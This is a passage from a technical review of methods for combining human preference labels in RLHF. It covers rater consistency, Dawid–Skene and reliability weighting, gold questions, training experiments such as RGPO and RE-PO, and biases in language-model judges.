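| Finding weaknesses in an app | 48.2 and 49.3 | 22% |
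| Overriding a reactor's safety systems | 79.6 and 64.7 | 24% |

Many raters changed their scores for the app prompts, but they changed them in both directions, so the averages barely moved. Adding raters would reduce this noise. With the reactor prompts, the wording moved the average by 15 points, and adding raters wouldn't remove that shift. The shift may not be an error, though. One researcher decided which prompts were equivalent, and the prompt with the higher score was an explicit request for ways to increase reactivity rapidly while ignoring alarms.

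### The 44 exact repeats

For a stricter test, Ghafouri and colleagues took the 44 inconsistent pairs in PRISM that had the same rater, prompt, response and model. The scores in each pair differed by 35 points on average. The researchers read each pair and sorted it into one of four classes.

| Class | Meaning | Cases | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-attitude | The rater has no preference | 25 (57%) | A polite reply to "Hello" scored 10, 50 and 100 |
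| Constructed preference | The rater forms a view on the spot | 14 (32%) | A neutral answer about Kanye West scored 87 and 54 |
| Measurement artefact | The rater misread or misunderstood the task | 4 (9%) | A response that only repeated the prompt scored 47 and 1 |
| Genuine but unsettled | The rater has a real view that is still forming | 1 (2%) | Agreement with a political statement scored 63 and 85 |

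The 57% is a share of the cases selected for inconsistency, not of all ratings. If raters had given similar scores on 40 other exact repeats, non-attitudes would make up 30% of the total, or 6% if there were 400 others. Ghafouri and colleagues acknowledge that they can't estimate how common non-attitudes are among consistent ratings.

They also couldn't observe whether a rater had a preference, so they inferred it from the content. They put all 18 cases with generic content, such as greetings, in the non-attitude class, and treated this as evidence that their classes are meaningful. But they had already used generic content as a typical sign of a non-attitude, so the match largely follows from how they assigned the classes.

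The interface may also explain some of the cases. After the opening turn, PRISM showed two responses from the same model, and for a short prompt these could easily be identical. Some of the 44 "repeats" may be two copies rated on one screen, not judgements made on separate occasions. Four of the nine published examples include a score of exactly 50, which could mean that the rater never moved the slider, if it started in the middle.

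When raters really have no preference, a soft label near 0.5 would record that, while a majority vote would turn their indifference into a preference.

### Why strict raters can look consistent

Ghafouri and colleagues report that less consistent raters are more lenient. In PluriHarms, the less consistent half of raters gave harm scores 13.2 points lower on average. Filtering out inconsistent raters flipped the majority label on 18.6% of prompts, with scores above 50 treated as harmful.

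This analysis measures each rater's consistency without using repeated ratings. The researchers divided the variance of a rater's scores within a harm theme, such as privacy, by the variance they would expect from random sets of the same rater's scores. A rater who distinguishes mild privacy risks from severe ones therefore counts as less consistent than one who gives every privacy prompt a similar score, even if the first rater would repeat every score exactly.

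The limits of the scale can also make strict raters look consistent. Suppose a lenient rater scores five prompts on a violent theme 60, 70, 80, 90 and 100. A strict rater who would score each prompt 40 points higher has to answer 100 every time, so their variance is zero. Dividing by the rater's overall variance doesn't fully correct for this. On mild themes, lenient raters look more consistent because their scores crowd near zero. The net effect depends on the mix of themes, and we can't tell how much of the 13.2 points it explains.

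The flipped labels show that the result depends on whose scores count, but they don't show which label is right. Removing raters at random would also flip some labels. If 52 of 100 raters call a prompt harmful, a random 50 of the 100 will have a majority the other way more than a quarter of the time. In a simulation with panels of five, Ghafouri and colleagues found that the label changed on 17 prompts when they drew only from the more consistent half of raters, and on 11 with only the less consistent half. They don't report a comparison with randomly chosen halves, which would show how many of these changes are related to consistency.

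### Defending a choice they didn't make

Psychologists have found that people often fail to notice when someone swaps the option they chose for one they rejected, an effect called choice blindness. Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, tested this with 50 online raters and comparisons from HH-RLHF. After a rater chose a response, a new page showed "the selected response" and asked for a reason. In 200 trials, the page showed the rejected response instead. Raters reported 18 of these swaps (9%).

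Wu concludes that preference labels don't reflect stable preferences. The experiment doesn't establish this, because raters chose before the swap and never chose again. They may have had a clear preference and then paid little attention to the next page, which showed only one response. In 69 trials, raters who didn't report the swap gave reasons that matched the response they had originally chosen. Wu lists test-retest stability as a question for future work.

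The experiment is stronger evidence about raters' explanations. In 42 trials, raters gave reasons that matched the response they had rejected. This is a reason for caution about the causes of disagreement that Yeh and colleagues report, which are based partly on what raters wrote about their choices.

### Weighting raters by self-consistency

Ghafouri and colleagues suggest multiplying each rater's training loss by a score for how consistently the rater answers repeated, reworded and reordered items. Developers would repeat 5–8% of each rater's items, with at least 20 other items between an item and its repeat. In their example, repeating 5% adds $250 to a $5,000 project. They say it "remains an open empirical question" whether filtering or weighting by consistency improves reward models.

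Zhang, Che and colleagues (2026), in *RobotEQ 3.0*, use a weight of this kind for a benchmark rather than for training. Ten participants chose which actions they would want a robot to take in 1,800 scenarios, and judged 20 of them twice. Each participant's weight in the overall score is the share of their decisions to select or reject an action that were the same both times. Zhang and colleagues reason that contradicting oneself may be an error in a study of personal preferences, even though disagreeing with other people isn't.

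This gives self-consistency an advantage over the Dawid–Skene model, which gave no weight to the smaller group in the earlier example of two groups with different preferences. Every rater in that example reported their own group's preference 90% of the time, so raters in both groups would repeat an answer 82% of the time. Weighting by self-consistency would therefore give them all the same weight.

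Weighting raters by how consistently they repeat their answers rewards consistent bias. Suppose two careful raters each choose the better response 80% of the time, with independent random slips, so they repeat 68% of their answers. A third rater picks the longer response 99% of the time and repeats 98% of their answers. If a developer assumes that all inconsistency comes from random slips and converts these repeat rates into log-odds weights, the careful raters get 1.39 each and the third gets 4.60, so the third rater decides every label. If the longer response is better half the time, the weighted vote is right 50% of the time, while a simple majority vote would be right 80% of the time.

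Ghafouri and colleagues recognize this problem and describe consistency as necessary but not sufficient for a valid label. "Necessary" seems too strong for close comparisons, where a careful rater with a weak preference may honestly answer differently on another day. Weighting raters by consistency would therefore give less weight to those who happen to get many close comparisons, as the Dawid–Skene model does.

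The weights are also hard to estimate. Ghafouri and colleagues recommend at least 15–20 repeats per rater, but even with 20, a rater whose long-run consistency is 68% could easily score anywhere from 48% to 88%. In their PluriHarms model, differences between raters account for about a tenth of the unexplained variation in the inconsistency ratio, and differences between harm themes for about half. If repeat ratings vary in the same way, one fixed weight per rater would miss most of the variation.

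The choice of formula also matters. Zhang and colleagues' participants selected an average of 2.24 of the five actions in each scenario. A participant who selected that many at random would repeat about half of their decisions and so get a weight of about 0.5. Selecting all five every time would give a participant the maximum weight of 1, even though it reveals no preference.

### Tired or distressed raters

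A rater's answers may also change with working conditions. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, propose that raters under sustained strain come to prefer responses that offer immediate emotional validation. The paper presents this hypothesis and a plan for an audit, but it contains no data from raters, and its numerical examples are illustrative. They cite evidence of strain mainly from content moderation and acknowledge that direct evidence from preference ranking is limited.

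By the paper's mathematics, such an effect would remain after averaging if strain pushed raters in the same direction. If a fraction f of labels comes from strained raters, and strain raises the probability of choosing a particular response by δ, the overall probability rises by fδ. With f = 0.2 and δ = 0.15, a response's expected share of the votes rises from 50% to 53%. As with any shared bias, adding raters who work under the same conditions doesn't reduce the shift, and a majority vote of three raises the response's chance of winning to 54.5%. If strain pushed raters in different directions at different times, its effects would tend to cancel out.

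Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk propose a pilot that would compare three training stages of an open model, Tulu 3, to see whether its responses to distressed users become more validating. The pilot wouldn't examine raters, and they note that it can't show whether raters' strain caused any change. A developer who knows who gave each label, and when, could test this more directly by having raters repeat the same comparisons early and late in a shift and checking whether they consistently favour more validating responses late in the shift.

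## Tests where the right answer is known

Repeat ratings can show that a rater is consistent, but not that the rater is right. To measure accuracy, researchers use items with known answers. They collect or simulate several votes on each item, apply different combining rules to the same votes, and count the wrong labels each rule produces. Because the votes are the same, any difference in accuracy must come from the rules.

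### Simulated raters

Beskorovainyi (2026), in *Machine Learning for Coding Retail Product Names to Consumer-Price Categories*, ran such a test for a system that sorts items on shop receipts into categories for price statistics. Raters decide whether an item belongs in a category, such as milk. The test simulated 1,500 items and twelve raters: five experts who were right 85–97% of the time, five mediocre raters at 58–72%, and two "adversarial" raters at 35–50%. Each item received three, five or seven votes from different raters.

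The test included majority voting, the Dawid–Skene model and a simple reliability weight from a real labelling system. Every rater starts with a weight of 1. After each item, the weight rises by 0.1 if the rater agreed with the weighted vote and falls by 0.1 otherwise, staying between 0 and 2. The table gives the share of correct labels, averaged over 60 runs.

| Simulated raters | Votes per item | Majority | Reliability weight | Dawid–Skene |
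|---|---|---|---|---|
| With two adversarial raters | 3 | 81.2% | 81.2% | 88.2% |
| | 5 | 87.3% | 88.1% | 94.4% |
| | 7 | 91.0% | 93.2% | 97.0% |
| Without adversarial raters | 3 | 85.4% | 85.4% | 88.7% |
| | 5 | 91.1% | 91.1% | 94.6% |
| | 7 | 94.2% | 94.2% | 97.2% |
| With adversarial raters and directional errors | 3 | 79.4% | 79.4% | 88.1% |
| | 5 | 84.1% | 84.4% | 95.0% |
| | 7 | 86.8% | 88.4% | 97.5% |

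In the first population, Dawid–Skene is six to seven points more accurate than majority voting, and it is slightly more accurate with three votes than majority voting is with five. Replacing the two adversarial raters with mediocre ones reduces its lead to 3.0–3.5 points, so about half of the advantage came from handling those two raters out of twelve.

The lead is largest when raters err more often in one direction than the other. In the last three rows, every rater is ten points less accurate on items that belong in the category and ten points more accurate on items that don't. Dawid–Skene allows for this bias, as it did for the rater who favoured longer responses in the earlier example, but majority voting does not.

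These results show how well the Dawid–Skene model works when its assumptions hold. The simulated raters err independently, so no misleading cue fools most of them at once, and their accuracy doesn't depend on an item's difficulty. Each rater also judges many items, about 375 even with three votes per item. The model estimates only 25 numbers from 4,500 labels, or 180 labels per number, compared with about 31 for MultiPref.

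### Why the reliability weight hardly helped

The reliability weight gave the same accuracy as majority voting with three votes per item, and gained at most two points with seven. Beskorovainyi attributes this mainly to the cap of 2 on weights. Anyone who agrees with the weighted vote more often than not eventually reaches the cap, and if everyone has a weight of 2, the weighted vote is just a majority vote. The median final weight was 2.0 for both experts and mediocre raters, whatever the number of votes. By the log-odds rule, a typical expert should count nearly four times as much as a typical mediocre rater.

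The adversarial raters' weights should at least have fallen, but with three votes their median weight was 1.9. This is probably because the system scores each rater against a consensus that includes the rater's own vote, which is a third of the total. The accuracies in the simulation imply that a typical adversarial rater, right only 42.5% of the time, agrees with a three-vote majority about 65% of the time. If the system instead compared this rater with the other two whenever those two agreed, agreement would fall to about 44%, and the rater's weight would drop. With more votes, each one has less influence on the consensus. The adversarial raters' agreement with a plain majority falls to about 56% with five votes and 51% with seven, and their median weights fell to 1.4 and 0.4.

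Leaving out a rater's own vote would therefore help against adversarial raters, but it wouldn't separate experts from mediocre raters, since both would still reach the cap. Without adversarial raters, the weight performed no better than majority voting at any panel size. Making twenty passes over the data changed accuracy by at most about a tenth of a point.

### Pairwise judgements

Tests on pairwise judgements show smaller gains. Xie, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Aggregate-then-Calibrate for Human-Centered Assessment with Theoretical Guarantees*, used 12,728 judgements by 624 raters about which of two texts was harder, drawn from 490 documents with known reading levels. They used Kendall's tau, the share of pairs in the right order minus the share in the wrong order, to measure how well each model's ranking matched the known levels.

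| Model | Assumption about raters | Kendall's tau | Pairs in the right order, ignoring ties |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bradley–Terry | All are equally reliable | 0.340 | 67.0% |
| Crowd-BT | Each has a fixed chance of reversing the answer | 0.354 | 67.7% |
| Thurstone with varying reliability (three versions) | Each perceives the gap with a different amount of noise | 0.368–0.375 | 68.4–68.8% |

The Thurstone model is an older relative of Bradley–Terry. In the version where raters vary in reliability, a rater prefers A to B with probability F(γ(s(A) − s(B))), where s is an item's score, F is an S-shaped curve and γ is the rater's precision. A careless rater has a low γ and does badly on close pairs, but still gets obvious ones right. With a logistic curve and γ = 0.5, the rater is right 63% of the time when the scores differ by 1.1 and over 99% of the time when they differ by 10. In Crowd-BT,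 a rater with a quality of 0.8 is wrong at least a fifth of the time, however large the difference. The Thurstone version seems to describe an inattentive but honest rater more realistically.

Xie and colleagues also prove that, if raters really do differ in precision and the model is correct, allowing for the differences gives more precise scores than treating all raters alike. The proof applies in the limit of unlimited data. In the reading test, each rater contributed only about 20 judgements, and the best model put less than two percentage points more pairs in the right order. Another standard Thurstone model scored 0.338 without a correction for reliability and 0.339 with one. (The researchers call this test semi-synthetic and describe simulating raters, so the scores may not come from the human votes alone.)

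Documents appear in about 52 judgements each on average, yet every model gets nearly a third of the pairs wrong. Carelessness among raters can't easily explain that many errors. Many documents probably have similar levels, and raters may also judge difficulty by different criteria from those that determine the official level. Weighting the raters better would fix neither problem.

Bugakova and colleagues tested their model of irrelevant cues on an earlier release of the same judgements. They added simulated raters who always chose the first passage, up to one for every real rater. Only their model's accuracy stayed stable. It was also the most accurate method before they added any simulated raters, which suggests that some of the real raters favoured one position too.

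Their method did less well against a mixture of biases. In a second test with search results, raters compared Yandex's first page with Google's results for a deliberately altered query, such as "Tom" in place of "Tom and Jerry". Half the added raters always chose the left-hand page and half always chose Yandex. Only the cue model and Crowd-BT picked the better system throughout. Crowd-BT was more stable, although it does not model cues, and the researchers do not explain why. In a separate simulation with 40 judgements per rater, the cue model's estimates of how strongly each rater responded to a cue had a correlation of only about 0.5 with the true values. Its estimates for individual raters are therefore rough, even when the developer has listed the right cues.

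### When the answer is a spread of opinion

In the tests so far, each item has one right answer. Kagrecha, Marklund and colleagues (2025), in *Granular feedback merits sophisticated aggregation*, instead tried to predict how a population's answers are distributed. They asked 39 people in Thailand 1,020 questions about social attitudes, such as how comfortable they feel discussing politics at family gatherings, on a scale from −5 to +5. They used the answers of some or all of the first 20 people as votes and those of the other 19 as the answer key.

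The researchers compared a simple average, which they pulled slightly towards the typical distribution, with a small neural network that learned from other questions how the first group's answers relate to the second's. They also collapsed the answers to five-point and two-point scales.

| Scale | Reduction in raters needed to match simple averaging |
|---|---|
| 2 points | About 6% (17 instead of 18) |
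| 5 points | 44% |
| 11 points | 54% |

For each point on the scale, simple averaging estimates the share of people who answer at or below it. It counts whether each answer is at or below that point but ignores how far below, while the neural network can use that distance too. If someone who is usually harsh gives a −1, for example, other people's answers are probably more positive. When the scale has only two options, answers don't contain this extra detail.

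The network needs a second group's answers to learn from, which offsets part of the saving. Kagrecha and colleagues work through an example with 10,000 questions, a five-point scale and a measure of error closer to those used in RLHF. The network needs 29% fewer raters per question, but the total number of answers falls by only 20% once they count the training data.

The gain on two-point scales was small, but Dawid–Skene gained six or seven points in the retail simulation, where votes also had two options. The results differ because the right answer is defined differently. In the retail simulation, some raters are wrong far more often than others, so identifying them makes the combined labels more accurate. If the aim is to estimate how opinion splits, each person's answer is a sample of that opinion and nobody is wrong, so weighting raters differently helps much less.

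### When majority voting is good enough

de-Marcos, Goyanes and Domínguez-Díaz (2026), in *Wisdom of the AI Crowd (AI-CROWD) for Ground Truth Approximation*, chose majority voting over the Dawid–Skene model on the grounds that it does better with 10–20 fairly accurate raters. They cite three earlier papers for this, but their own experiment doesn't compare the two methods, so it can't confirm the claim. It does show a situation in which reliability weights would have little to add.

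In the experiment, eleven language models sorted texts whose human labels were known. On news stories with four possible topics, the models' accuracy ranged from 81% to 91%. If their errors were independent and spread evenly across the three wrong topics, the best possible weights would be so similar that the topic with the most votes would always win, and the weights would matter only for breaking ties. Typical accuracies varied more widely in the retail simulation, from 42.5% to 91%.

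The majority vote ranked between second and fourth across the five tests and never beat the best single model. But the best model changed from task to task. Gemini 2.5 Flash came first on the news stories and second to last on film reviews, so a developer without the answers would have had trouble choosing the best model.

The results also show that agreement with the majority can be a misleading estimate of reliability. de-Marcos and colleagues scored each model by how often it agreed with the majority. On the news stories, Gemini 2.5 Flash was the most accurate of the eleven models but came tenth in agreement, while the model that agreed most was only sixth in accuracy. If the models erred independently, this could happen only by chance. Many of them must have made the same mistakes, and the more accurate model's agreement score fell because it avoided them. Weights based on agreement would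 have given the most accurate model less influence than almost any other. Dawid–Skene normally starts from the majority labels, so it has the same risk.

A more complex model also needs enough labels from each rater. Someone who is right 80% of the time could easily score between 60% and 95% on 20 questions, which puts their log-odds weight between 0.4 and 2.9. With 375 questions, the range narrows to about 76–84%, and the weight to about 1.2–1.7. These ranges assume that the developer knows the answers. The estimates are less certain if the model also has to infer the answers from the votes. Majority voting is probably safer for a large pool of raters with similar skill and few labels each.

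### Testing the raters with gold questions

Developers can also hide items with known answers among the ordinary ones, and use them to test raters. These are called gold questions. Liu, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions*, adapt them to preference data. In one version of their model, a rater makes a careful choice with probability θ and otherwise guesses. If a share p of careful people would choose the expected response, the rater chooses it with probability

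θp + (1 − θ)/2.

They conclude that gold questions should have answers on which careful people nearly all agree. Suppose a developer wants to distinguish a rater who is always careful from one who guesses a fifth of the time, with a 5% chance of error either way. If the careful rater chooses the expected response 95% of the time, the other chooses it 86% of the time, and about 110 questions are enough. If those rates are 60% and 58%, the developer needs about 6,500. Catching someone who always guesses takes only about seven questions when careful raters choose the expected response 95% of the time.

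Gold questions should look like ordinary ones, since raters who recognize the tests can make an effort only on those. In experiments on Prolific, a platform for online studies, gold comparisons revealed more about raters' behaviour than the usual attention checks, which tell people what to answer.

Some developers might pay a bonus to raters who pass. The researchers compare what a company gains from such a bonus with what it would gain if it could observe effort directly. With n gold questions, the shortfall shrinks in proportion to 1/√(n log n), so four times as many questions cut it by slightly more than half. Ordinary statistical tests improve much faster as n grows. The improvement is slower here because raters respond to the test and can reduce their effort by an amount too small for it to detect.

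Gold questions are less useful for detecting bias. A rater who always picks the longer response will pass every question whose expected answer is the longer one. Developers could include questions where the shorter response is better, but they have to suspect the bias first. The researchers use reward models to find suitable questions, which could make this problem worse if the models also favor longer responses.

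Having an expert check ordinary comparisons is less efficient. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025) calculate in *How Humans Help LLMs* that, even under optimistic assumptions, reliably assessing one rater takes at least 100 to 500 checks on three of four preference datasets. This is because most of the comparisons are close. If 60% of careful people prefer A, a careful rater and a careful expert agree only 52% of the time, while a rater who guesses agrees with the expert 50% of the time. On the fourth dataset, where preferences are mostly clear, far fewer checks are enough.

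The same paper proposes showing raters some comparisons twice. A rater who guesses gives the same answer both times on half of them, and the paper assumes that a careful rater does so on nearly all of them, even where people disagree. Checking self-consistency could then take far fewer labels than expert checks, but this depends heavily on the assumption. If careful raters repeat 90% of their answers, it takes about 200 repeated comparisons to distinguish a careful rater from one who guesses a fifth of the time. If they repeat only 68%, as participants did in the three-day retest, it takes nearly 1,900.

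### From answer keys to preferences

These tests support Dawid–Skene most strongly for questions of fact, when raters differ widely in skill and each gives many labels. Some preference comparisons resemble questions of fact because they have a right answer, such as when only one response contains a wrong date. A developer could create such comparisons by inserting errors into good responses. Success on them would be evidence that raters and combining rules handle factual errors well, but not that they handle tone, length or taste well.

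*How Humans Help LLMs* points out that most preference comparisons have no true label. A benchmark with an answer key can't show how a combining rule treats reasonable minority views, since anyone who disagrees with the key is wrong by definition. A rule can even raise its score by giving consistent dissenters less weight.

Developers can still test combined labels without an answer key, much as Kagrecha and colleagues did. They can set aside some raters, combine the votes of the rest, and check how well the result predicts the held-out raters' choices. This works even if opinions differ, as long as the held-out raters represent the people whose preferences the developer wants to learn. Like any check against other people's labels, it can't detect a bias that both groups share.

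## Experiments that train models on differently combined labels

More accurate labels don't guarantee a better model. A reward model learns from thousands of comparisons, so it may average out random errors in the labels. A merging rule that drops comparisons also leaves less training data. Researchers can isolate the effect of merging by applying several rules to the same set of votes and training the same model on each version, with everything else fixed.

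### One set of ratings, five merging rules

Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment*, come closest to this design. They asked 1,095 people in the United States and Germany to rate 1,761 responses to prompts about gender. A model without safety filters wrote the responses, and was sometimes given instructions such as "answer as someone who believes in patriarchy". About three people rated each response for toxicity on a five-point scale. The researchers combined these ratings using five different rules and trained seven language models with DPO on each set of combined ratings. GPT-4o-mini then scored the models' answers from 0 (not toxic) to 1 (highly toxic). The last column gives the average change in this score relative to the models before training.

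| Rule | Labels left for training | Change in toxicity |
|---|---|---|
| Keep every rating as its own example | 5,475 | −0.242 |
| Average the ratings and round | 1,761 | −0.229 |
| Take the most common rating, with ties broken at random | 1,761 | −0.158 |
| Take one rater's rating | 1,761 | −0.146 |
| Keep only responses with identical ratings | about 260 | −0.039 |

Keeping every rating reduced toxicity 53% more than majority voting did, and Ali and colleagues conclude that disagreement among raters carries a meaningful signal. But keeping every rating also provides three times as many labels as majority voting. The researchers used equal amounts of data when they compared demographic groups, but they don't report doing the same when they compared merging rules.

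Comparing the one-rater rule with keeping every rating suggests how much the number of labels matters. One rater's rating estimates the same quantity as the full set, only with more noise, as the first section explained for votes. The gap of 0.096 between the two rules should therefore come from the number of labels and not from how the rules treat disagreement. That gap is larger than the 0.084 by which keeping every rating beats majority voting. The consensus rule's weak result may simply reflect how little data it had left, since raters disagreed on about 85% of the responses.

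Averaging is the more informative comparison with majority voting, because it leaves the same number of labels and still reduced toxicity 45% more. However, averaging also discards disagreement. Ratings of 3, 3 and 3 average to 3, and so do ratings of 1, 3 and 5. The result therefore doesn't show that preserving disagreement helps.

A more likely explanation is that three raters choosing among five options often have no majority. If they answer 1, 2 and 4, the majority rule picks one of the three ratings at random, while the average rounds to 2. If raters chose at random, all three would differ 48% of the time. Real raters agree more than that, but the majority rule must still often have used one rating picked at random, which would explain why it did little better than the one-rater rule.

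This advantage disappears when raters choose between A and B, because rounding the average of their votes gives the majority label. The finding is therefore much more relevant to graded scales such as HelpSteer3's than to plain votes. Ali and colleagues also found that the effect weakened to −0.225 when they collapsed the scale to three points and to −0.198 when they collapsed it to two, though the two-point version dropped all neutral ratings and so had fewer examples.

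A larger fall in toxicity isn't proof of more accurate labels either. Most of the seven models were "uncensored" versions without the usual safety training, so a rule could score well just by pushing them harder in the right direction. The rules had no clear side effects on general knowledge. By my count of the published results, the average change on a 1,000-question test ranged from +0.1 to −1.1 percentage points, which is too small to separate them. (Two of the models scored about 24% and 25% before training, roughly what guessing would achieve on four-option questions.)

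### What reliability estimates add

RGPO estimates each rater's reliability with the Dawid–Skene model, uses those estimates to relabel the comparisons, and gives less weight in training to comparisons on which reliable raters split. Huang and colleagues compared it with an equal-weight vote on the same data. In their main benchmark, AlpacaEval 2, a language model compares the trained model's answers to 805 prompts with those of a GPT-4 model. The "length-controlled" win rate corrects for the judge's tendency to favor long answers. They also used Arena-Hard, a set of 500 harder prompts.

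For Llama-3-8B trained with DPO on MultiPref, RGPO raised the length-controlled win rate from 35.6% to 38.3% and the Arena-Hard win rate from 43.7% to 46.6%. The experiments covered twelve combinations of two models, three training methods (DPO and its variants SimPO and IPO) and two datasets (MultiPref and HelpSteer2). The length-controlled win rate rose in all twelve, by 0.1 to 11.7 points, with a median of 2.4. The Arena-Hard win rate rose in ten and fell by about a point or less in two.

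Some of these gains mean only that training did less harm. Plain DPO on HelpSteer2 made Llama worse on all three measures, and with RGPO it scored higher than before training on only one. The 11.7-point gain came from SimPO on the same data. Plain SimPO cut the model's raw win rate from 32% to 12%, while adding RGPO resulted in 26%, still lower than before this training.

Huang and colleagues removed one part of the method at a time to find out which part helps. They also tried a simpler filter that drops labels raters had marked as unsure or as guesses.

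| Llama-3-8B with DPO on MultiPref | Length-controlled win rate | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|
| Equal-weight vote | 35.6% | 43.7% |
| Equal-weight vote plus weights for consistency | 35.8% | 42.5% |
| Equal-weight vote without unsure labels | 36.1% | 45.2% |
| Estimated labels without weights | 37.5% | 45.4% |
| Full RGPO | 38.3% | 46.6% |

Weights for consistency had almost no effect on their own, and the estimated labels account for most of the gain. Those labels differ from the equal-weight vote partly because 29% of comparisons count as ties, instead of 12%. RGPO excludes ties, so it trained on 7,424 comparisons instead of 9,177, or 19% fewer. Huang and colleagues also report that each pass over the data took 19% less time. The smaller dataset is enough to explain this, though they credit the method's focus on high-quality labels.

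The model labels contested comparisons as ties because raters' answers are hard to predict when neither response is better. For example, suppose that 20% of comparisons are true ties, A is better in 40% and B is better in 40%. Raters facing a true tie answer A 35% of the time, B 35% and "tie" 30%. When A is better, they answer A 80% of the time, "tie" 12% and B 8%, and the figures for A and B swap when B is better. If four raters answer A, A, tie and B, an equal-weight vote favours A. The model gives a tie a probability of 49% and A only 47%, so RGPO drops the comparison.

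Much of the benefit could therefore come from dropping contested comparisons, which doesn't require estimating who is reliable. The confidence filter is a poor test of this because it removed only 4% of the labels, though it still achieved about half of RGPO's gain on Arena-Hard. A developer could test whether the reliability estimates add anything by dropping the 1,753 comparisons with the smallest vote margins instead.

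The size of the gain is also uncertain. Huang and colleagues report one random seed, and their results vary with λ, the constant that controls how much the weights differ. Across six values of λ, the length-controlled win rate ranged from 36.1% to 39.1% and averaged 37.4%. The best result came from λ = 3, which gives a unanimous vote a weight of 0.66 and an even split 0.50. These weights are so similar that the result should be close to training without them, yet it was 1.6 points higher. Differences of that size may be mostly chance. All six settings beat the equal-weight vote, so some improvement seems real, but it is probably closer to two points than three.

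The HelpSteer2 results provide even less evidence about reliability, because RGPO had to treat each position in that dataset's lists of labels as a rater. Differences between positions could reflect differences between the comparisons rather than between the raters. For example, the two responses' scores are further apart in the fourth and fifth positions. If the labels are listed in the order they were collected, those positions mostly contain labels for contested comparisons, which got extra raters.

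### Letting the model judge the labels

RE-PO keeps the votes separate and uses the model being trained to estimate how likely each vote is to be correct. Cao and colleagues tested it on MultiPref, estimating a separate reliability for each of the 227 raters. Compared with plain DPO, RE-PO raised the length-controlled win rate from 28.8% to 31.8% for Mistral-7B and from 36.7% to 41.1% for Llama-3-8B. The gains were similar with a second judge, from DeepSeek, at 2.7 and 4.1 points.

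RE-PO's gain on MultiPref may not come from knowing who gave each label. On datasets built from UltraFeedback prompts, RE-PO treated all the labels as one rater's and still beat DPO by 7.0 and 3.3 points. Running RE-PO on MultiPref with one reliability shared by all raters would show how much the raters' identities contribute.

Without rater identities, RE-PO can still flag labels that conflict with the model's own predictions. One UltraFeedback prompt asked for a topic number and nothing else. Both responses began with the right number, but the label favoured one that went on to invent and answer a string of further questions, some of them incorrectly. RE-PO estimated a probability of about 4% that this label was correct. RE-PO also had a higher length-controlled win rate than label smoothing, which treats every label as slightly doubtful, in six of eight comparisons. Identifying particular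 doubtful labels therefore seems to work better than treating all labels as equally doubtful.

The gain of 7.0 points is probably too high, because it comes from the best of eight settings that Cao and colleagues tried for the initial reliability and the speed of its updates. That setting reached 35.5%, against 28.5% for plain DPO. The other seven averaged 31.3%, a gain of about 2.8 points. As with RGPO, every setting beat plain DPO.

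Cao and colleagues also injected random errors into copies of a dataset and found that RE-PO's estimates closely tracked the true error rates. Random errors are the easiest kind to detect because the correct labels consistently contradict them. If most raters shared a mistake, the model would learn it, and RE-PO would then treat it as correct.

### What the judges reward

These win rates measure which answers a language model picks, which can differ from the ones people would pick. In Huang and colleagues' experiments, training Llama on MultiPref with SimPO raised its length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2 from 30% to 60%, but its Arena-Hard score fell slightly, to 36%. With RGPO added, training raised the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model's raw win rate against the GPT-4 model from 43% to 85%. Training on a few thousand comparisons is unlikely to have improved its answers that much. It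 more probably moved the model towards a style that the judge model tends to pick.

Language-model judges are a particular problem for research on disagreement. *Diverging Preferences* reports that one such judge picked a winner in 74% of MultiPref comparisons where raters diverged and 73% of those where they agreed. When raters were split over whether a model should comply with a request or refuse it, the judge preferred the compliant response in 68% of comparisons and the refusal in 18%. On unclear prompts, it scored answers that covered several interpretations 8.5 out of 10 on average, and requests for clarification 6.9. A training method that reflected a minority's preference for refusals or clarifying questions would lose points on a benchmark scored by such a judge, even if it represented the raters better.

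Jha found that LLM judges agree more with crowdworkers than with experts, so a merging rule that gives experts more influence could produce better answers but score lower. Adding a second judge helps only if its biases differ from the first one's. Ali and colleagues had two people check 50 responses for toxicity. The two agreed with GPT-4o-mini 85% of the time, but this doesn't show whether the remaining errors favour one merging rule.

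The models trained in these experiments were also small, with 1 to 14 billion parameters. Huang and colleagues suggest that larger models may be less affected by noisy labels, in which case careful merging would help them less. Larger models would still learn any bias in the combined labels.

### Majority labels or all labels

Researchers can test reward models without a language-model judge by checking the models' scores against votes held back from training. *Diverging Preferences* trained Bradley–Terry reward models on majority labels and on all individual labels, then tested them on 500 held-out comparisons from each dataset. Training on every vote is nearly the same as soft-label training, so this is also the most direct test of soft labels.

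Models trained on majority labels and models trained on all labels were about equally accurate. On MultiPref, the majority-label model agreed with 66.3% of the individual raters' preferences and the all-label model with 64.8%. On HelpSteer2, the figures were 68.3% and 67.8%. With 500 comparisons, differences this small could easily be due to chance. No model could reach 100%, because when raters disagree, any prediction differs from at least one rater's preference.

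Training on all labels made the model less confident, as the theory predicts. On MultiPref comparisons with high agreement, the average probability it gave to its preferred response fell from 0.79 to 0.67. But its confidence fell on comparisons in general, and it did not learn which ones people disagree about.

The researchers measured this with AUROC, the probability that a model ranks a random diverging comparison as more divisive than a random comparison with high agreement. Random guessing scores 0.5. They took a small gap between the two responses' scores as a prediction that raters would disagree. On MultiPref, the model trained on majority labels scored 0.458 and the one trained on all labels scored 0.438, both slightly worse than guessing.

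One reason may be that the reward model scores each response separately, not each comparison. If half the raters prefer a long answer and half prefer a short one, soft labels push the two answers towards equal scores. But the same model also learns from comparisons in which nearly everyone prefers the longer answer, and these train it to score longer answers higher. To predict the split, the model would have to infer from the text alone that this prompt divides people.

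Even equal scores would be ambiguous, because they could mean that nobody sees a difference or that two camps feel strongly in opposite directions. The researchers' alternative predicts a mean and a variance for each response, so that the difference between two responses follows a bell curve. A difference within half a point of zero counts as a tie, up to 1.5 points as a slight preference, and anything beyond that as a strong one. Training adjusts the curve to match the raters' actual mix of answers. Here are two curves with the same average lead for A of 0.5 points:

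| Standard deviation | B much better | B slightly better | Tie | A slightly better | A much better |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0% | 2% | 48% | 48% | 2% |
| 2 | 16% | 15% | 19% | 19% | 31% |

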